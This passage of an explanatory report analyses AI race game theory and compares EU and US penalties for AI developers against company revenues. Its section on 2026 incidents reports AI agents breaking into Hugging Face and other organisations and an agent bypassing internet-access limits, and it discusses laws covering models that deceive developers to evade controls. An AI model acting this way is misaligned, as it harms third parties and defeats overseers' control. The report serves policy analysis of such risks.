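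| Risk of disaster for a company that is always unsafe | Better for the companies as a group | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe development | Unsafe development |
| 33% to 78% | Safe development | Unsafe development |
| Above 78% | Safe development | Safe development |

Only the middle zone needs regulation. In the low-risk zone, a rule that suppressed unsafe development would leave the companies worse off, which the researchers call over-regulation. But the model counts only the companies' earnings. Han and colleagues found the same three zones when a disaster also hurt the rival company, but they didn't include harm to the public. If disasters also harmed the public, safe development would be better for society at some risk levels below one third.

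Being found out has little effect on an unsafe company in a short race. With a prize of 10,000 and 100 steps, an unsafe company that beats a safe one earns prize money at a rate of 150 per round. It loses only 2.4 in a round when it is found out, which is far below the minimum penalty needed to deter it.

In a very long race, the income from each round matters more than the distant prize, and the same penalty can be too strong. If unsafe companies are found out half the time, the payoffs above favour safe development at every level of risk. Yet when the risk is below one third, the companies would earn more if they were all unsafe.

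### Sanctions that slow a rival down

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds companies that always develop safely and slow down any rival that was unsafe in the previous round. These companies might do this by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate. Slowing a rival down also slows the punisher.

This punishment can work even when it slows the punisher as much as the target. In the extreme case, both companies stop and neither finishes, so the punisher pays for its safety work and gets nothing in return. But punishers still share the prize when they race each other. An unsafe company now wins nothing against a punisher and only half the prize against another unsafe company, at the risk of a disaster. Safe development then does better than unsafe development whenever that risk is above one third,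 so the punishment works throughout the middle zone.

Han and colleagues contrast this with games such as the public goods game, where punishment promotes cooperation only if it reduces the target's payoff much more than the punisher's. The difference is probably that a company that has been stopped loses its chance at the prize, which is worth far more than a round's income.

Over-regulation occurs when sanctions slow the punisher a little and its rival a lot. If a safe company gives up 0.3 of its speed to reduce an unsafe rival's by 1, it moves at 0.7 and the rival at 0.5. The safe company then wins the race however low the risk is, even in the zone where the companies would all earn more by being unsafe.

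Rewarding safe rivals by speeding up their development doesn't cause this problem, but it usually reduces unsafe development in the middle zone less than sanctions do. The researchers therefore suggest rewards when the risk is unknown and strong sanctions when it is known to be high.

### Punishing only broken promises

A regulator could avoid over-regulation by imposing sanctions only in the middle zone, but it would have to know the risk before the technology existed. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes a rule that doesn't require this knowledge. Before the race, each company can offer to commit to safe development, and the commitment holds only if both agree. If a company then breaks its promise, its partner or an outside institution slows it down. A company that declines to commit faces no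 sanction, whatever it does.

They found that this reduced unsafe development in the middle zone more than punishment alone did, without suppressing it in the low-risk zone. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares the two kinds of sanction with no sanctions and reports the same pattern.

In the main version of the model, a company can decline to commit and race freely, but a rival that was willing to commit then develops unsafely. The company that declined therefore races against an unsafe rival for half the prize, with the full risk of disaster. Two committed companies also get half the prize each, more slowly but without that risk. Committing is the better choice if the risk is above one third and making the commitment costs little, and the sanction is needed only to stop companies from making false promises. This can't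 fully explain why companies commit, because outcomes were similar in a variant where companies willing to commit stayed safe even without an agreement.

Under this rule, if two companies take the same risk, only the one that promised not to is punished. The penalty depends on dishonesty rather than on the harm a violation might do. That makes sense if the aim is to leave low-risk innovation alone, but it does little to protect the people either company could harm.

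In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) give a different reason to target sanctions. In their simulations, unsafe development was much less common when a few companies had many more competitors than the rest. They suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry by intervening with only a few companies.

Like most evolutionary models of punishment, these have only one kind of violation, so they can't test the fit-the-crime condition. Han and colleagues also kept the sanction's effect on speed the same however often the rival had been unsafe. Only the risk of disaster scales with the violation, since a company that is unsafe half the time runs half the risk of one that is always unsafe. The models can still show how large a penalty should be and whom it should target.

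### Adding a milder violation

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the race small enough to work through by hand, with the same income per round as above. A company gains 1.4 per round from unsafe development, whether its rival is safe (2.4 instead of 1) or unsafe (2 instead of 0.6). If we ignore the prize, an expected sanction of 1.4 cancels this gain.

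Comparing flat and graded sanctions requires a second violation in the game. As an illustration that isn't part of the study, suppose a company can also gain 0.6 per round by testing its systems less thoroughly than it should.

| Expected sanction for the mild violation | Expected sanction for the full violation | Net gain from the mild violation | Net gain from the full violation | What the company does |
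|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.4 | Full violation |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.9 | −0.1 | Develops safely |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | Develops safely |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.4 | Full violation |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Mild violation |

If the regulator can impose an expected sanction of 1.5, the flat schedule deters both violations as well as the graded one does. Grading matters when the expected sanction can't exceed 1. The company then profits from the full violation even under the maximum sanction, and the regulator can steer it towards the mild violation only by barely punishing it. As in the economics of criminal penalties, this leniency would also encourage mild violations by companies that would otherwise have been safe.

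### Adding the prize

The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company that is ahead at the end wins 100, or each gets 50 if they are level. Only a company that wins or ties can suffer a setback, which wipes out all its earnings. The risk is proportional to the share of rounds in which it acted unsafely, up to a maximum that the experimenters set at 10%, 60% or 90%.

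Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, the rival is always safe and the maximum risk is 10%.

| Unsafe rounds | Chance of a setback | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 59.0 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 109.2 |
| 6 | 6.7% | 109.6 |
| 9 | 10% | 109.4 |

A single unsafe round puts the company half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize. That round gains the company about 50, and five more add only 0.4. The smallest penalty that would deter the company is therefore about 51 whether it plays one unsafe round or six, although six rounds are six times as dangerous.

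A flat expected penalty of 51 works well in this game. A uniform fine per round would have to exceed 50 to deter the first unsafe round, so a company would pay more than 450 for nine unsafe rounds, nearly four times the most it could earn.

If the expected penalty can't exceed 13, no schedule will make the company develop safely throughout. Under a flat penalty of 13, it still does best with six unsafe rounds. A penalty of 1.4 per unsafe round, which comes to at most 12.6, makes it stop after one. This reduces the chance of a setback from 6.7% to 1.1%. As in the token game, scaling the penalty with the violation helps because the penalty is capped. When the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, the company would stop after one unsafe round even without a penalty, because the danger to itself deters it.

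Earnings jump sharply after the first unsafe round because the whole prize goes to whoever is ahead, by any margin. In a real market, a larger lead would probably bring larger profits, so the minimum deterrent penalty would rise more with the violation. The rival might also stop developing safely once it fell behind.

### What people and language models did

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play this race and compared them with 340 people from an earlier experiment by Domingos and Han. The only sanction was the risk of a setback.

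People chose unsafe development in 56% of the first five rounds. Among the language models, the rate ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33%. An evolutionary version of the game predicts that raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% will cut unsafe play from 98% to about 2%. Domingos and Han found no clear difference in people's play between those two risk levels.

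The setback is a graded penalty, and people hardly responded when it became 50% steeper. This is a reason for caution about setting penalties by calculating payoffs. The best predictor of people's choices was what their rival had done in the previous round. That is only a correlation, but it suggests that people in a race pay more attention to each other than to a distant risk.

The language models based their choices on different factors. Claude Sonnet 5 responded mostly to its rival's past behaviour, two Gemini models to the level of risk, and GPT-5-nano to how far ahead or behind it was. Each model's behaviour also varied much less between races than human behaviour varied between people.

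Some of these choices may not reflect an understanding of the game. When the researchers tested an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. A sanction that works by changing expected payoffs may have little effect on a player that can't calculate them. Larger and newer models probably do better, but the race alone doesn't show this.

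### Racing until the other firm catches up

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied a race in which firms can violate an agreement by any amount, small or large. Each of two firms chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, which is less than 1. When the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. The risk usually rises as that lead grows, and never falls.

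A firm's own capability raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's capability lowers them at a smaller rate β. The firms can advance together at speed *g* without any risk, or they can both race. Racing together makes their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). A firm that races while its rival's speed stays the same gains more, (1 − *g*)α, because the rival's progress doesn't reduce its profits any further.

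Fudenberg and Koh compare these gains with the effective hazard, the constant risk of disaster that would give racing forever the same value it has under the actual risk. If α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, the two gains are 0.5 and 1.

| Effective hazard | Which pattern is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing |
| 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing |

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that falls behind races until it catches up, and then both firms advance together again. Suppose the leading firm is level with safety research and paces itself at a speed of 0.5, while the lagging firm races at 1. A lead of 0.1 disappears after 0.2 units of time, and a lead of 0.4 after 0.8. The lagging firm therefore races for longer when the lead is larger, which looks like a punishment that fits the crime.

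This interpretation is not Fudenberg and Koh's own, and it holds only in part. The follower races because higher capability is profitable, whether or not its rival has done anything wrong. A leader that is too far ahead of safety research may also race forever, in which case the follower never catches up.

Pacing doesn't require a graded response. Fudenberg and Koh show that the firms can also sustain it by racing forever after any departure, however small. This response is flat, like the simple penal codes of repeated games. As long as the risk never gets so high that racing forever stops being a credible threat, it works whenever both firms prefer permanent pacing to permanent racing. The catch-up response requires the same preference.

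Below the lower threshold, no response can sustain permanent pacing, however harsh or well graded. A firm that races from a level start can't fall behind, because its rival can't go faster than full speed, so it is guaranteed at least the profits it would earn if both firms raced. Any penalty that pushed its profits below that level would have to come from outside the race.

The catch-up response would probably have an advantage if firms made mistakes, because a small overshoot wouldn't end cooperation permanently. The model can't show this because both firms in it see each other's progress perfectly and never make mistakes.

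### Hidden capabilities

AI companies often have more capable systems internally than the public has seen. Fudenberg and Koh therefore added a delay between developing a capability and releasing it. A firm can race in secret throughout the delay. By the time its rival notices, the firm leads by (1 − *g*) times the delay, and the rival can't close the gap if the firm keeps racing.

Their formula gives the longest delay at which pacing can last. With the figures above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9 whenever the firms are ahead of safety research, that delay is about 0.61 units of time, where one unit is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. If the hazard is 0.6, the longest delay is only about 0.09. Less dangerous races thus require faster disclosure, because the risk does less to discourage cheating. Below the lower threshold, pacing fails with any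 delay, and at or above the upper threshold, it lasts with any delay.

In the middle range, the response again does not scale with the violation, since both firms race forever once a departure is discovered. A more finely graded response wouldn't help, because the departing firm profits from its lead before anyone can respond. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay by placing outside evaluators inside the companies, and give METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, as an example.

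### One company's restraint or a rule for all

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines what happens when only one company slows down. In its model, each of three labs chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its systems more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, and labs that finish earlier are more likely to win a commercial prize. With the paper's chosen figures, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against each rival by 2.5.

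When the labs race, they spend 50% of their computing power on this research and reach the end of the critical period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. The common rule that is best for the labs cuts the share to 0.06%, lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the probability to 6%. If only one lab adopts the 0.06% share, the others reduce theirs to 35% and the probability falls only to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as under the common rule.

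Each lab races because it gets the whole benefit of its head start but counts only its own share of the damage. At the racing speed, a lab would accept a month's delay only if it cut the cumulative risk measure by at least 8.3 percentage points. Labs acting together would accept the same delay for a cut of 0.25 points.

Gan's model has no penalty schedule, but its formulas can show how much a lab would gain by breaking the common rule. The table gives approximate figures for a lab that breaks the rule while the other two stay at 0.06%.

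| Lab's research share | Head start | Gain in its expected payoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33% | 14 months | 40% | 8% |
| 3.1% | 32 months | 70% | 16% |
| 7.7% | 39 months | 70% | 22% |
| 50% | 51 months | 40% | 39% |

The largest violation is by far the most dangerous, but it gains the lab less than the two moderate ones. A head start of 32 months already makes the lab very likely to win the prize, so going faster mostly increases the chance that everyone dies. The smallest penalty that would deter a violation therefore rises with the size of the violation at first, then falls for very large ones. A flat penalty worth about three quarters of what the lab expects to earn under the rule would deter all of these violations.

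That pattern depends on the assumed danger. The 75% figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range. If racing were much safer, the risk to the lab itself would discourage the largest violations less. The model also leaves out harm to anyone besides the labs. That harm is a strong reason for society to penalise the fastest racing most heavily, even where a smaller penalty would deter it.

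Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to limit speed wouldn't last, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't limit speed, so in the model the labs race as fast as before.

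## Penalties that AI developers face today

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. The accord is voluntary and, as Gan notes, sets no penalties. A company that broke it would lose some trust but pay nothing unless it had also broken a law.

Such laws now exist, though most are very new. The European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many tasks, like those behind chatbots) on 2 August 2026. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York will start enforcing its own in January 2027. Illinois requires large developers to file a disclosure statement from January 2027 and to publish a safety framework from January 2028.

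### European fines

The EU's AI Act sets separate penalties for AI systems in general (Article 99) and for general-purpose models (Article 101). Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists the maximum fines under Article 99 as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, €15 million or 3% for breaking various other duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving the authorities misleading information. The limit is the higher of the two amounts, or the lower for small and medium-sized companies, according to Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*.

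The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a single maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine companies that intentionally or negligently break the rules for general-purpose models, mislead it or refuse to let it evaluate a model. When setting the amount, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, along with any commitments the company has made, for example under the EU's voluntary code of practice.

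Gravity is the factor closest to harm. Duration probably reflects both harm and gain, since a company that skips tests for a year saves more than one that skips them for a month. The list doesn't include the company's gain or its past violations.

The limit also rises with the company's turnover. For the same violation, a provider with a turnover of €50 billion can pay up to €1.5 billion, while one with €5 billion can pay up to €150 million. This partly corrects for the fact that a fixed fine deters rich violators less than poor ones. But the limit stays at €15 million for any provider with a turnover below €500 million, which is 30% of turnover for a provider with €50 million.

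The Commission's AI Office looks for violations, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to dangerous models, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11*. The office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August 2026, Mondaq reports in *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety and security, while others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. In October, the Commission was still reviewing replies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which adds that a request doesn't mean a company has broken the rules.

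### State penalties in the United States

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have nearly identical penalty clauses. The clauses apply to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company owes a penalty if it fails to publish required safety documents, makes misleading statements about safety, fails to report a serious incident or doesn't follow its own safety framework.

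In California, New York and Illinois, the penalty depends on the severity of the violation. California caps it at $1 million per violation, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15*. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* cap it at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

| Rules | Highest penalty | What it rises with | Who can detect or report violations |
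|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 99 | €35 million or 7% of turnover | Type of violation, company size | Mostly national authorities |
| EU, Article 101 | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Nature, gravity and duration of the violation, company size | AI Office, scientific panel |
| California | $1 million per violation | Severity | The developer itself, its employees, the public |
| New York | $1 million, then $3 million | Severity, repetition | The developer itself, the public |
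| Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million | Severity, repetition | The developer itself, its employees, the public, outside auditors from 2028 |
| White House accord | None | – | Auditors |

On paper, the state laws meet the fit-the-crime condition up to the cap. New York and Illinois also take repeat violations into account, as did many of the communities Ostrom studied. But none of the three laws defines severity, so the attorneys general and the courts will have to decide whether it means harm, risk or the developer's gain.

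The listed violations don't include causing harm itself. A developer that followed its framework and reported promptly would owe nothing under these clauses even after a disaster, though it could still be liable under other laws. Each developer also writes its own framework, and the bill sets no particular standards for it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). A cautious company that promises a lot therefore has more promises to break than a careless one that promises little. Han and colleagues' model of voluntary commitments has a similar weakness, because only broken promises are punished in it.

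The definition of a reportable incident is narrow too. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows that the July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required developers to report any loss of control over a model that caused property damage. In the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Stealing, altering or gaining unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) also counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls counts if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe and doesn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. The last category is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over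 $1 billion in damage.

California's legislators cut the state's penalty cap from $10 million to $1 million shortly before passing the bill. New York approved caps of $10 million and $30 million, then reduced them to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King calls the new penalties "modest" and reports that the governor pressed for the reduction.

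### How long it takes to earn the fine

Recent revenue figures for the leading developers are rough. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) relies on a single source, and *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) relies on unnamed sources. Both figures are annualised, meaning they project recent revenue over a whole year.

The table shows how long two companies would take to bring in revenue equal to various penalties. One has just enough revenue for the state laws to apply, and the other has the revenue that Reuters reported for Anthropic.

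| Penalty | Revenue of $500 million a year | Revenue of $65 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (maximum for a first violation in all three states) | 17.5 hours | 8 minutes |
| $3 million (maximum for a later violation in New York or Illinois) | 2.2 days | 24 minutes |
| 3% of turnover (EU, general-purpose models) | 11 days | 11 days |
| 7% of turnover (EU, banned practices) | 26 days | 26 days |

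State fines would be tiny for the larger company even if its true revenue were only half the reported figure, because it would still take in $1 million in about 16 minutes.

The European fine may also be less than 11 days of current revenue, because the Commission uses turnover from the previous financial year. *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026) reports the company's annualised revenue for 2025. If its actual turnover that year was $20 billion, 3% would be $600 million, which OpenAI would earn in about three days at $70 billion a year.

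However, a penalty has to outweigh only the gain from a violation, not the developer's total revenue. The developer would earn most of that revenue without the violation, and spends much of it on chips, electricity and salaries.

Suppose a company with revenue of $65 billion can release a new model two weeks early by skipping a safety test that its framework requires. If the model adds 5% to its revenue and costs little to run, skipping the test gains the company about $125 million. California would have to prove about 125 separate violations, and win the maximum penalty for each, to cancel that gain. An EU fine of 3% of revenue would be $1.95 billion, which would deter the violation if the company had more than a 6.4% chance of paying it.

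The real gain could be much larger if being first wins customers for years, as in the models where the leader takes the whole prize. It could also be much smaller. A company that fails to publish a safety document might save $200,000 in staff time, and a $1 million penalty deters this if the chance of paying it is above 20%. That chance is probably high, because anyone can notice that a document is missing. The state caps are therefore reasonable for paperwork violations, but the gains from more serious violations can grow far beyond them.

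### Daily penalties

Two recent proposals would fine developers for each day of a violation. The RAISE Act 2.0 would fine a developer up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. A repeat violation that lasted 30 days could cost $90 million. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that a US Senate bill would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

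Like the fine per token in the token game, a daily penalty gives a violator who has already started a reason to stop, as long as the penalty exceeds the daily gain. In the example of the skipped test, the company gains about $8.9 million a day, so even $3 million a day wouldn't deter it. A company with revenue of $500 million would gain only about $68,000 a day from the same violation, so $1 million a day would be more than enough. A flat daily rate is therefore either too low for the larger company or far higher than the smaller one requires. A daily rate set as a share of revenue would fit both better.

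Illinois already has a daily penalty of $1,000 for operating a frontier model without filing the required disclosure statement. A full year of violations would cost $365,000, which the larger company earns in about three minutes.

### Remedies other than fines

The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Suppose a company earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU. Keeping all its models out for three months would cost it 5% of its annual revenue, compared with a maximum fine of 3%. Restricting a single model would cost less, but the loss would still rise with the model's commercial value. In this respect the remedy resembles the Japanese villages' practice of taking back an illegal harvest.

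A restriction also stops the dangerous activity, while a company can pay a fine and carry on. But a restriction hurts customers who depend on the model, so regulators may hesitate to impose one. As in Andreoni's argument about juries, a threatened penalty deters less when officials are reluctant to carry it out.

In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. This requirement is close to a licence, but a developer can meet it by filing information and paying a fee, without making its models any safer.

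Other laws can apply to AI companies too. In July 2026, Italy's data protection authority fined Character Technologies, which runs a service for chatting with artificial characters. Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children* reports that the fine was partly for the company's privacy notice, which remained in English for more than a year after the service launched in Italian. The authority had opened its investigation in November 2024, about 20 months earlier. An AI developer can release several new models in that time, and such a late penalty deters less if the company cares mostly about the near future.

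### What followed the intrusions of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part. According to OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), the company later paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

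Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

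On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a much broader pause covering training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

If the September incident caused the broader pause, the response wasn't proportional to the harm, because contacting a chatbot seems far less harmful than breaking into another company. Repetition may explain the pause better, since a second failure gave OpenAI more reason to doubt its safeguards. But *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) linked the pause to earlier incidents involving US government websites. There are too few cases to establish a pattern, and the companies chose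 these pauses themselves as precautions.

The pauses may still have cost more than any state penalty. If a two-week pause delays a new model by two weeks, the company loses about $125 million, based on the figures in the earlier example. But a company that pauses voluntarily can decide when to resume, and a less careful rival might not pause at all.

Senator Hawley also opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating the whole industry (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). That investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, according to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), so the disclosure can't have prompted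 it. As of early October, no regulator appears to have fined either company for the intrusions.

The state laws might not have helped much. California's definition of a reportable incident usually excludes an intrusion that injures nobody and does limited damage. The attorney general could still seek a penalty if the developer had broken its own framework or misled the public, but the penalty couldn't exceed $1 million per violation.

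### Would steeper penalties work?

The case for steeper penalties is that the current ones are too small to deter the largest companies from serious violations. Under a $1 million cap, courts can't punish a dangerous shortcut much more severely than a misleading report, because even the maximum fine is trivial to a company that earns that much in minutes. Raising the cap would let courts impose larger fines for worse violations, and basing it on turnover would keep the maximum significant as companies grow.

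However, steeper penalties can encourage companies to hide violations. Suppose a California developer has broken its framework and must report an incident that would reveal the breach. If it reports, it pays $1 million. If it stays silent and someone finds out, it pays $1 million for the breach and another $1 million for not reporting the incident. Staying silent is cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is below 50%.

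| Penalty for the breach | Penalty for silence | Silence is cheaper if the chance of discovery is below |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million | 50% |
| $100 million | $1 million | 99% |
| $100 million | $100 million | 50% |
| $1 million | $99 million | 1% |

Raising only the penalty for the breach would thus give companies more reason to conceal it. This is another case of marginal deterrence, with concealment as the further offence. Lawmakers could instead raise the penalty for silence by more than the penalty for the breach, or reduce the penalty for companies that report their own violations. The three states' penalty clauses don't mention such a reduction, although a court could perhaps treat an honestly reported violation as less severe.

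Article 99 has the same weakness. A company can be fined up to 7% of its turnover for using a banned practice, but only up to 1% for misleading the authorities about it. If the authorities can impose both maximum fines, a company can expect a lower fine from lying than from admitting the practice, unless the chance of discovery is above 87.5%. Article 101 does better because it caps the fine at 3% for either violation, which lowers that threshold to 50%.

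Outside auditors and employees can make violations more likely to be discovered. From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company, and its payment can't depend on what it finds. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, so a strict auditor may find it harder to win the next contract.

Another objection is that steep fines could ruin small companies while large ones pay them easily. The state laws avoid this by exempting developers with revenue of $500 million or less from the main penalties. California's legislators had earlier set that threshold at $100 million. But a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's revenue, and a company with little revenue and a lot of investors' money could train a very dangerous model. It would still have to report serious incidents under all three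 laws, but the penalty clauses for failing to do so wouldn't apply to it. RAISE Act 2.0 would narrow this gap by covering any developer that has spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years.

No fine is large enough for the worst outcomes. Suppose a violation creates a 1% chance of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, about five times the maximum EU fine on a company with a turnover of $65 billion. If the catastrophe happened, the company couldn't pay for the damage and might not survive to pay anything, so a penalty that comes only afterwards can't deter the risk enough. Authorities have to penalise the skipped test or broken safeguard before it causes harm, and keep the model off the market until the developer has fixed the problem.
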